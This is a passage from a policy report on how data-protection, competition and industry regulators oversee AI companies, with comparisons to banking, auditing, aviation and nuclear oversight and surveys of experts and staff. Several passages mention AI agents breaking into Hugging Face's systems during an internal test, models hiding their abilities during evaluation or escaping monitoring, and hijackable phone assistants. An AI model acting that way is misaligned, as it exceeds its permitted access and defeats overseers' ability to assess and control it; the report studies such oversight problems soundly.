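Data-protection and competition authorities don't need a company's consent to investigate it. They can demand documents, and many can impose large fines or order a company to stop using data. They enforce laws written without frontier AI in mind, so their cases mostly concern how a company obtained its data or treated its rivals. The authorities have often changed what AI developers do with personal data, but a court overturned their best-known fine against an AI developer.

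### Patient records at the Royal Free

In September 2015, the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust in London, agreed to let DeepMind process partial records of about 1.6 million patients. According to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*, the records identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury. The case shows how an AI company got its data. It can't be used to judge how well the company's AI worked, because Streams applied a standard NHS formula rather than machine learning.

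The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998 when it gave patient records to Google DeepMind. The trust had not adequately informed patients, who would not have expected their records to be used this way. HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) lists at least four breaches. The ICO ruled against the trust rather than DeepMind because the trust was legally responsible for deciding how to use the records.

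The ICO could impose fines of up to £500,000 but imposed none. In *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, A&O Shearman doubts that the case met the legal test of a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the regulator instead asked the trust to sign an undertaking, a formal promise that is not itself a statutory power. The trust had to find a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect patients' confidentiality, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. Streams could keep using the data in the meantime.

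The trust chose its own auditor, the law firm Linklaters, but the Information Commissioner received the results and could publish whatever she thought appropriate. By contrast, METR's and Apollo's agreements let AI companies redact the public reports.

The ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) reported that the trust had done everything required and that the ICO had no remaining concerns about how Streams used personal data. However, the ICO disagreed with the audit's approach to confidentiality, which considered what a clinician's conscience would allow. The ICO thought the test should be what patients expect, but it could not settle the point because the duty of confidence comes from common law, which is outside its remit. Hospitals still lacked a clear answer almost four years after the agreement.

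### DeepMind's own reviewers

When DeepMind launched DeepMind Health in February 2016, it also appointed its own panel of outside reviewers, including Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, and Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament. The panel met quarterly and published an annual report. In *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote on DeepMind's behalf that the reviewers had "full access to our work". In 2018 the panel urged the company to explain how it made money, according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (2018).

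That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, and the panel ended. According to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, a spokesperson said the panel had been a governance structure for a British entity that was becoming part of a global effort. Techzine, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, describes disputes over the panel's access to information, whether its recommendations were binding, and how independent DeepMind was of Google. If that account is right, the panel had less access than DeepMind had said.

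The ICO was still following the case in 2019, when it told hospitals what legal documents they would need before Streams moved to Google. The panel lasted less than three years, and DeepMind ended it through a reorganisation, without having to dismiss anyone for a critical report. Today's embedded evaluators are in much the same position.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs people's rights. It lets national authorities demand information, enter premises and order a company to stop processing data.

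On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a form that let people object to their data being used in training. The Garante had no ability to test the model, but it obtained these changes because it could shut OpenAI out of the Italian market.

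The penalty came much later, in November 2024, when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, giving users too little information and failing to report the breach. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports that OpenAI also had to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

In March 2025, the Court of Rome suspended the decision by the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, to fine OpenAI €15 million under the GDPR. It annulled the whole decision a year later. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court considered only jurisdiction and never examined the alleged violations. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border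 cases. According to Rijo's *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*, the court held that the Garante lost jurisdiction when OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, before the Garante reached its decision.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the cancelled decision the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind. The one-stop-shop rule spares companies from contradictory orders and lets one authority get to know them well. But after this judgment, a company can change its regulator during an investigation by opening an office elsewhere. The judgment also does not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on people's data.

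### Posts on Facebook, Instagram and X

Meta and X have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads their supervision. In June 2024 it asked Meta to delay training AI on Europeans' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta agreed. Meta claimed a legitimate interest in using the posts. That December, the board of European data-protection authorities accepted that such an interest could justify training if the company needed the data and people's rights did not outweigh the interest.

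Meta started training in May 2025 after changing its plans in response to the Irish commission. It gave users clearer notices and an easier way to object, and promised to filter the data and report back on how well its safeguards worked. The same month, a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop the training. The Irish intervention delayed Meta by about a year and gave users more protection, but Meta still used the public posts of adults who did not object.

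X used Europeans' public posts to train its Grok models. In August 2024, the Irish Data Protection Commission asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop the practice, the first time it had used this power. X agreed within days to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and made that commitment permanent in September. The settlement did not require X to destroy any model already trained on the posts. In April 2025, the commission opened a formal inquiry into whether X had processed the posts lawfully.

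### Orders to delete models

American regulators have gone further than the Irish commission by ordering companies to destroy models as well as data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and any facial-recognition models it had developed with users' data, and to confirm the deletions in a sworn statement.

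In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled an FTC case over its Kurbo app, which had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. The company paid $1.5 million and had to destroy models built with the data. In 2023 the FTC reached a settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to delete models built from customers' images.

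None of these companies was a frontier developer. The same penalty would cost a frontier developer far more. Suppose a model cost $300 million to train and 0.01% of its training data was unlawful. An order to delete every model made "in whole or in part" with that data would destroy the $300 million investment. Even a 10% chance of such an order has an expected cost of $30 million, more than the $20 million saving in the earlier examples.

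Regulators may hesitate to order the deletion of a model that millions of people use when only a tiny part of its training data is at issue, and developers have no reliable way to remove only what the model learned from that part. Compliance is also hard to check. Executives can be prosecuted for lying in a sworn statement, but an inspector can't easily prove that no copy of the weights remains. If the developer has already published the weights, deletion achieves very little.

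### Making Google share its search data

Competition authorities usually want data shared with other companies rather than deleted. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, mainly by paying to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. By the time he chose remedies, chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. He explained in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that the remedies therefore also had to stop Google from extending its dominance to generative AI.

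Google must give "qualified competitors" some of its search index and user data, and supply them with search results for five years while they build their own systems. AI companies such as OpenAI can qualify, but Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* notes that they may not train language models on the supplied results. Each competitor must meet data-security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security, and show every year that it still plans to compete. The government thought occasional audits would be enough, but Judge Mehta preferred yearly certification because an audit might discover misuse of the data only after the damage was done.

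A five-member technical committee will monitor Google's compliance. The federal government, a group of states and Google each choose one member, and a majority of those three choose the other two. Google pays the committee, but members can't work for Google or its competitors while they serve or for a year afterwards. They can interview staff, copy documents, visit any premises and examine Google's systems, source code and algorithms. Google had proposed much narrower access that excluded source code.

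On paper, these powers are stronger than those in any of the voluntary agreements with AI assessors, because Google can't cancel them and can only ask the judge to settle disputes. The arrangement also separates paying for the oversight from choosing who does it, as the reform in Gujarat did. But the committee may use its access only to enforce this judgment. It could study Google's code to check whether rivals were getting the right data, but not to find out whether Gemini could help someone make a weapon.

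The practical effect remains uncertain. The Knight-Georgetown Institute fears that Judge Mehta narrowed the data-sharing plan so much that it may not work. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government also appealed, seeking stronger remedies. In May, Mehta refused to suspend the data sharing during the appeal because it was too early to know what harm it might do. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports that the licence terms, privacy safeguards and recipients were still unsettled. In October, both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

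### Opening Android, and who decides which rivals are safe

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for the largest online platforms without requiring proof of a monopoly. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified two of Google's duties under the act, according to its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). From January 2027 Google must share anonymised search data with other search engines, including chatbots that search the web. From July 2027 users of Android phones should be able to call up a rival AI assistant by voice and let it act inside other apps.

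These decisions are binding but carry no fines, because they clarify a duty rather than find a breach. The Commission can punish breaches in separate proceedings. A week later it fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search and restricting app developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

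Sharing data or phone functions lets more companies build a capable product. A safety check tests whether a product is dangerous, whoever built it. The two aims support each other when customers can leave a careless supplier. They conflict when sharing puts sensitive data in more hands, or gives control of someone's phone to an assistant that an attacker can hijack. More competitors can also make the race more dangerous, as in Gan's model.

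Google objected that the measures could undermine privacy, safety and security, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU forces Google to open up Android and its search engine*. The Commission partly gave way. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) compares the final Android decision with the April draft and finds that rivals now need certification for five features, including reading data from other apps and operating the screen for the user. Google, or a body it approves, issues the certification. Certification may require that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and Google can suspend an assistant if it has evidence of serious harm to users.

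An agent that controls a phone can spend money or send private messages, so the risk is real. But Google sells a competing assistant, Gemini, and these capabilities are among the most valuable to its rivals. The Commission will struggle to tell whether a refusal is justified or just convenient for Google, because phrases like "adequately hardened" set no measurable standard. In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission refused to let Apple decide which companies could benefit. A tester with no product to sell, such as a government AI institute, could handle certification with less of a conflict of interest.

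### The lawsuit over slowing down

Competition law can also restrict cooperation meant to make AI safer. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the case centres on 12 September, when Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The subscribers say that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying customers nationwide.

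They argue that rivals are not allowed to agree to compete less. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

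American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, and for most others they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. Safety is not a general excuse for such restraints. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Court reasoned that if competition itself causes the danger, changing the law is up to Congress.

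The subscribers still have to prove an agreement. Public endorsements of the same idea by several executives are weaker evidence than a joint timetable, and courts don't treat similar behaviour alone as proof of a conspiracy. The subscribers may also struggle to show damages, since METR's autumn assessment found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

The legal risk depends on what companies agree to do. Warning each other about a new kind of attack, or developing a shared test that each company may use as it likes, restricts competition very little. Promising not to train models beyond a common limit, as in OpenAI's perplexity proposal, restricts the product itself and is much riskier. The White House's support for the accord doesn't remove the risk, because official encouragement is not an exemption from Congress. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to challenge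 a plan, but customers can still sue for three times their losses.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it helps if each firm knows that its rival has paused. But an auditor who told one company about another's release plans could also become the channel for an illegal agreement. It would be safer for the auditor to report to a regulator, which could then set a limit for everyone. Companies may lawfully ask for such a rule and obey it, so those that want a common limit have an antitrust reason to prefer external oversight to a private agreement.

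### What these authorities cannot judge

Data-protection and competition authorities have lawyers, economists and investigators with decades of experience reading the records of uncooperative companies. They can find out whether a company had a right to its data, misled its users or shut out a rival. They have much less experience judging whether a model can help make a biological weapon, hides its abilities during tests or escapes its monitoring, and the laws they enforce seldom cover these questions.

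The break-in at Hugging Face shows a gap in breach reporting. The GDPR generally requires an organisation to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the agents reached personal data, that duty would have fallen on Hugging Face, which held the data, and not on OpenAI, whose agents broke in. Hugging Face would have reported whose information was exposed, but it could not have explained why the agents attacked or whether they might do it again.

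A safety regulator could still copy the legal tools. Mehta's technical committee is a useful model because a court can give outside experts access to a company's staff, systems and code at the company's expense. A similar committee with specialists in AI evaluation could have questioned OpenAI about its safeguards, which METR could not do under its agreement with the company.

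## What other industries' records show

Specialist bodies have overseen banking, corporate accounting, aviation and nuclear power for decades, and they have the technical staff that data-protection and competition authorities lack. Writers on AI policy tend to cite each industry for one lesson, usually about how oversight fails, because the best-documented cases are disasters.

### Banking: examiners who saw the problem

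Government examiners work year-round in the offices of the largest American banks. They can question staff and read the banks' books, and their agencies can fine a bank or restrict its business. Embedded evaluators at AI companies are in a similar position but are not backed by an agency with these powers.

Reviews of the 2008 financial crisis found that access and legal power had not been enough for effective oversight. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, concluded in 2011 that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study its failings. Beim found that examiners deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors. One person he interviewed said they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks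 of starting the job.

Much the same thing happened at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after tripling in size in two years. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks, according to Regulatory Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded in its own review that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to get the known ones fixed. Supervisors were unwilling to be hard on the bank's managers, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Fed Faults Itself, Silicon Valley Bank Executives for Collapse* (2023). They also delayed acting to gather more evidence. Michael Barr, who led the review, wanted a culture that "empowers supervisors to act in the face of uncertainty", according to American Banker's *Fed's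 Barr*.

American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* notes that the Fed's review also blamed a softer supervisory policy and a 2018 law that loosened the rules for mid-sized banks. Because the Fed was judging itself, its admissions of fault are more convincing than the share of the blame it assigned to Congress.

An AI evaluator would have more reason to hesitate than Silicon Valley Bank's examiners did. Bank examiners have standard measures of capital and liquidity, and the bank was failing its own liquidity tests. An evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities has no comparable measure to cite.

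One remedy is to decide the consequences in advance. Since 1991, American law has required regulators to take specified steps when a bank's capital falls below specified levels. This didn't help at Silicon Valley Bank, because the rules let the bank leave unrealised losses on its bonds out of the calculation, so its capital looked adequate until shortly before it failed. An automatic rule for AI would have the same weakness if it relied on a single test score. A rule based on unresolved findings might work better. For example, a company that left a serious finding open for 30 days could lose the right to expand its internal use of the model.

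Bank examiners kept their warnings to Silicon Valley Bank confidential until it failed. Regulators have good reason for this secrecy, because bad news can start a run. The bank's depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. A critical report is unlikely to make an AI company collapse overnight, so its evaluators can publish far more than bank examiners can.

### Company accounts: checking the auditors

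The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen was therefore auditing work it had helped design, and it risked losing more than half of its Enron fees if it upset the client. Yet the $52 million total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. An AI auditor with only two or three clients would depend far more on each one for its revenue.

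Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted the consulting that auditors could do for their audit clients, though companies still choose and pay their auditors. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. The board inspects audit firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it must publish the results.

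The inspectors reopen a sample of finished audits and ask whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. If not, they record a deficiency. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the results for the six largest firms:

| Share of inspected audits with a deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
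| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB put the deficiency rate at 46% in 2023 and expected 39% for 2024. These figures overstate the problem, because inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky. A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. But two decades after Enron, auditors were still signing many opinions without enough evidence.

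#### A better profession or a weaker regulator?

For the four largest firms together, the rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates that a drop this large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times, and that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. The author suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, but calls this speculation because the process is secret.

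The evidence is mixed on whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient. EY credits the lower rate to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Inspectors still found faults in a third of the audits they reviewed at BDO and Grant Thornton, and in 66% of those they reviewed at brokerage firms, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). So they haven't become lenient with every firm, although they may have with the most politically influential ones. Enforcement did slow. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 28 actions over audits in 2025 before the chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five afterwards. The calculation of chance can't establish why the rate fell either, because it could also have fallen if inspectors changed which audits they selected.

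Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Outsiders could misread a falling deficiency rate unless they also knew whether the inspectors had kept their budget and independence. Publishing the draft findings alongside the final ones would help.

The PCAOB's method could still be useful for AI. Even when nobody can tell which of two AI auditors is right, an inspector can judge whether each had enough evidence for its conclusion, for instance by checking whether it read the transcripts or relied on the company's averages. But accountants have detailed standards for what counts as enough evidence, and AI auditors would have to write theirs first.

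Brundage and colleagues also take warnings from accounting. Financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, and they can turn into box-ticking. The public tends to believe an audit guarantees honest accounts, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Readers of an AI audit could likewise mistake it for a guarantee of safety.

### Aviation: the manufacturer's own checkers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every American aircraft design. It has too few engineers to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let qualified people at the manufacturers do part of the work. Under the current programme, which dates from 2005, these authorised representatives act for the FAA while staying on the company's payroll. The representatives were supposed to handle familiar, low-risk designs and leave new or safety-critical ones to the FAA.

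*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of a House committee, describes how delegating certification work to the manufacturer failed. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the aircraft to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the design, Boeing had 79 of 91. The aircraft included new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

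In 2016 one of Boeing's checkers, an authorised representative, raised concerns inside the company about the software activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor data, the two conditions behind the crashes. Boeing did not adequately change the design. The representative did not tell the FAA, and no rule required him to. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond in four seconds, but Boeing had no duty to disclose the result.

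In a Boeing survey that November, 39% of the representatives reported "undue pressure". FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own engineers in Boeing's favour, which the committee's staff called regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules, and the staff took this as proof that the rules were inadequate.

Delegation can't be the whole explanation, because American airlines had an exceptional safety record under the same system. From 2010 to 2018 they flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death. In 2011, less than eight years before the first 737 MAX crash, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill praised the FAA's use of manufacturers' engineers as a good example of industry and government sharing experts.

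The United States has since kept the system but reformed it. A 2020 law limited self-certification of safety-critical systems. Since September 2022, the FAA has required manufacturers to report any interference with their representatives, who can speak freely to FAA officials at any time. OpenAI's agreement gives Apollo much less freedom to use what employees say.

The FAA (2026) also tested whether it could trust Boeing with one task again. From September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing's staff alternated weeks issuing the certificates that finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft need before they can fly. After eight months of comparable findings, the FAA returned the whole task to Boeing in July 2026. This was a sensible experiment, but it tested only production, and MCAS was a design fault.

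Like Boeing's representatives, AI companies' internal auditors know the product well and depend on the company for their careers. An outside evaluator could copy the FAA's experiment by repeating the company's safety tests on every second model and comparing the results. The comparison would be harder to interpret than in aviation, where both sides inspect against the same approved design. Outside evaluators also have much less time, often a few weeks, whereas the FAA spent more than three years on the 737 MAX.

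Brundage and colleagues conclude from the 737 MAX that AI auditors must be genuinely independent of the company. They also warn that overseers without their own expertise can become "rubber stamps". The record supports the second lesson more strongly, because the FAA was formally independent and still approved the aircraft.

### Nuclear power: rivals who inspected each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter recommended changes, and that year the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO is a non-profit funded by the companies' dues. By the time of the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to Oil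 & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015), the former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), describes how the industry inspects its own plants. Experienced operators, some on loan from other companies, inspect each plant and give it a numerical grade. The grades are confidential, but the industry's chief executives put pressure on peers whose plants do badly. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

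The operators had strong reasons to accept this. Another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute to the damages after a serious accident at any plant, so the owners in effect insure each other, as the blogger Jack Devanney points out. He adds that insurance would be almost impossible to get for a plant outside INPO. Ellis also mentions an ultimatum that made INPO membership compulsory in practice.

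The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has always worked alongside a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC enforces a legal minimum and can shut a plant, while INPO asks for more than the minimum. The NRC also relies on INPO to accredit training. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

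The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island, though INPO deserves only part of the credit because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. The arrangement is now under strain. Only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for suppliers, and the NRC plans fewer inspections. Nieh justifies the reduction by the strength of the industry's own safety culture, but the new companies will not be part of that culture if they stay out.

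#### Why INPO is hard to copy

Ellis is also the best critic of attempts to copy INPO, although he was not writing about AI. The nuclear industry had one crisis that changed everyone's view. Its companies served different regions, so they competed little. They used nearly identical technology and had few trade secrets, so they could let each other's engineers into their plants.

Frontier AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods, as Anthropic's redactions showed. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed people but did not threaten to close the industry. Even a shared fate may not be enough, since the laboratories in Gan's model have one and still race. A law that made every developer help pay for damage caused by another's model would give developers a reason to inspect each other, but it would not stop them from competing.

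The oil industry shows what can happen without INPO's independence. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards that the government often adopted as regulations, while also lobbying against costly rules. Industry officials told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's standards had drifted towards the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, though many of the same companies worked in both.

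The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill wanted the oil industry to create an independent safety body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in addition to strong federal regulation. The industry instead set up the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies on its behalf. The AI companies that signed the White House accord have a similar conflict of interest, because they have agreed to develop safety standards together and also lobby on AI law.

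### Where the comparisons fail

| | Agreed standards | How failure shows | Pace of change | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Banking** | Capital and liquidity rules | Losses and runs | Usually slow, but a bank can triple in size in two years | Thousands, with a few giants |
| **Company accounts** | Detailed accounting and auditing rules | Corrected accounts and bankruptcies | Slow | Thousands of companies, six large auditors |
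| **Aviation** | Airworthiness rules | Crashes and near misses | Years for each design | Two main makers of large airliners |
| **Nuclear power** | Licence conditions and operating standards | Shutdowns, leaks and accidents | Decades for each reactor | 26 American operators in 2010 |
| **Frontier AI** | Few; companies write their own frameworks | Incidents that the company may not notice | Months between major models | A handful |

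The most serious difference is the lack of agreed standards for AI. An examiner, accountant or aircraft inspector can usually compare their findings with a written rule. AI auditors often have to decide what counts as safe before they can check a model, which gives the company more room to dispute an unwelcome finding.

Because there are few frontier AI developers, a regulator could station a team at each one, which no banking regulator could do at every bank. But the public would also have few cases from which to judge an auditor's quality. Brundage and colleagues note that demand for product testing eventually created a large industry of qualified laboratories. Six developers may not create enough demand to do the same for AI auditing, unless the law also requires companies that deploy AI in hospitals or banks to buy audits.

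Brundage and colleagues don't present any of these industries as a gold standard, and they accept that lessons from them don't solve the problems peculiar to AI. The best-known examples are also a skewed sample, because Enron and the 737 MAX are famous for failures of oversight, while nobody can count the frauds and crashes that oversight prevented. Although these cases show how overseers go wrong, they are therefore poor evidence of how often that happens.

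## What experts, company staff and the public say they want

Large majorities in American and British polls want someone outside the companies to test AI before release, and safety experts said much the same in 2023. The size of the public majorities depends heavily on how pollsters word the question. This support has come without a disaster comparable to the accident at Three Mile Island, after which nuclear operators accepted outside inspection. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build ways to slow the field down.

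### Experts in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 of whom answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The survey contained 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, meaning companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of mental tasks. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

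On third-party audits of models, 98% agreed, which in a sample of 51 means everyone but one person. Support was weaker for several measures that would open up more of the company or involve a government:

| What AI companies should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Have third parties audit their models | 1.8 |
| Accept more outside scrutiny as models become more capable | 1.6 |
| Have third parties audit how the company is governed | 1.3 |
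| Register large training runs with a government body beforehand | 1.1 |
| Treat internal deployment much like public release | 1.0 |
| Notify a government body before deploying a powerful model | 0.9 |
| Let other AI companies scrutinise their work | 0.7 |

Company employees were the least keen on notifying a government, averaging 0.5, compared with 1.0 in civil society and 1.5 among academics. But the groups were small, with 25 respondents from AI companies and 13 from each of the other two, and the difference was not statistically significant. Across all 50 items, company employees agreed more than the others.

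The 98% is less impressive given that a majority of respondents supported 49 of the 50 practices. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording contributed to this agreement. It's easy to favour an audit when nobody has specified its cost or what the auditor would see. The statements were also about what companies should do, so agreement doesn't imply support for a law. The researchers chose the experts themselves and acknowledge a probable bias towards people they knew.

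The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It predates every law on frontier models described above, and the modest score for internal deployment might be higher if the survey were repeated now, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems from an internal test.

### The letter from company staff

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to back international work on methods and institutions that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories argue that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

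*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The letter doesn't ask for a slowdown now, or for audits or licences, though it mentions stronger oversight as one thing that extra time would allow.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows 1,134 signatures on the first day. Of these, 533 came from staff at Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories include Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. A signature is poor evidence that someone wants licensing, since Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed despite having criticised the June executive order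 as compulsory approval of models in disguise.

A letter also can't show what share of a company's staff agrees with it. In a survey, researchers ask a chosen sample the same question and count those who say no. This letter lists only people who agreed, and those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen it. 533 signatures would be about a quarter of the staff at a company with 2,000 employees, but only about a tenth at one with 5,000.

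The staff's own executives had already signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Some employees may have signed because signing was popular, and others might have held back if it had meant opposing their employer. Almost a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names from the public list, so outsiders can't tell what jobs they do. Those named include researchers, a recruiter and an account executive.

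The letter is good evidence that many senior people at competing companies will publicly support a common way to slow down. In their comments, they differ on how to create one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

### What the public wants

Many polls on AI oversight come from organisations that favour stricter rules. The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, ran its own survey and published the wording in *AI Toplines* (2026). Verasight, a polling company, paid for the survey in its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a poll on which Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Gallup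 surveyed people from 25 April to 5 May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* (2026).

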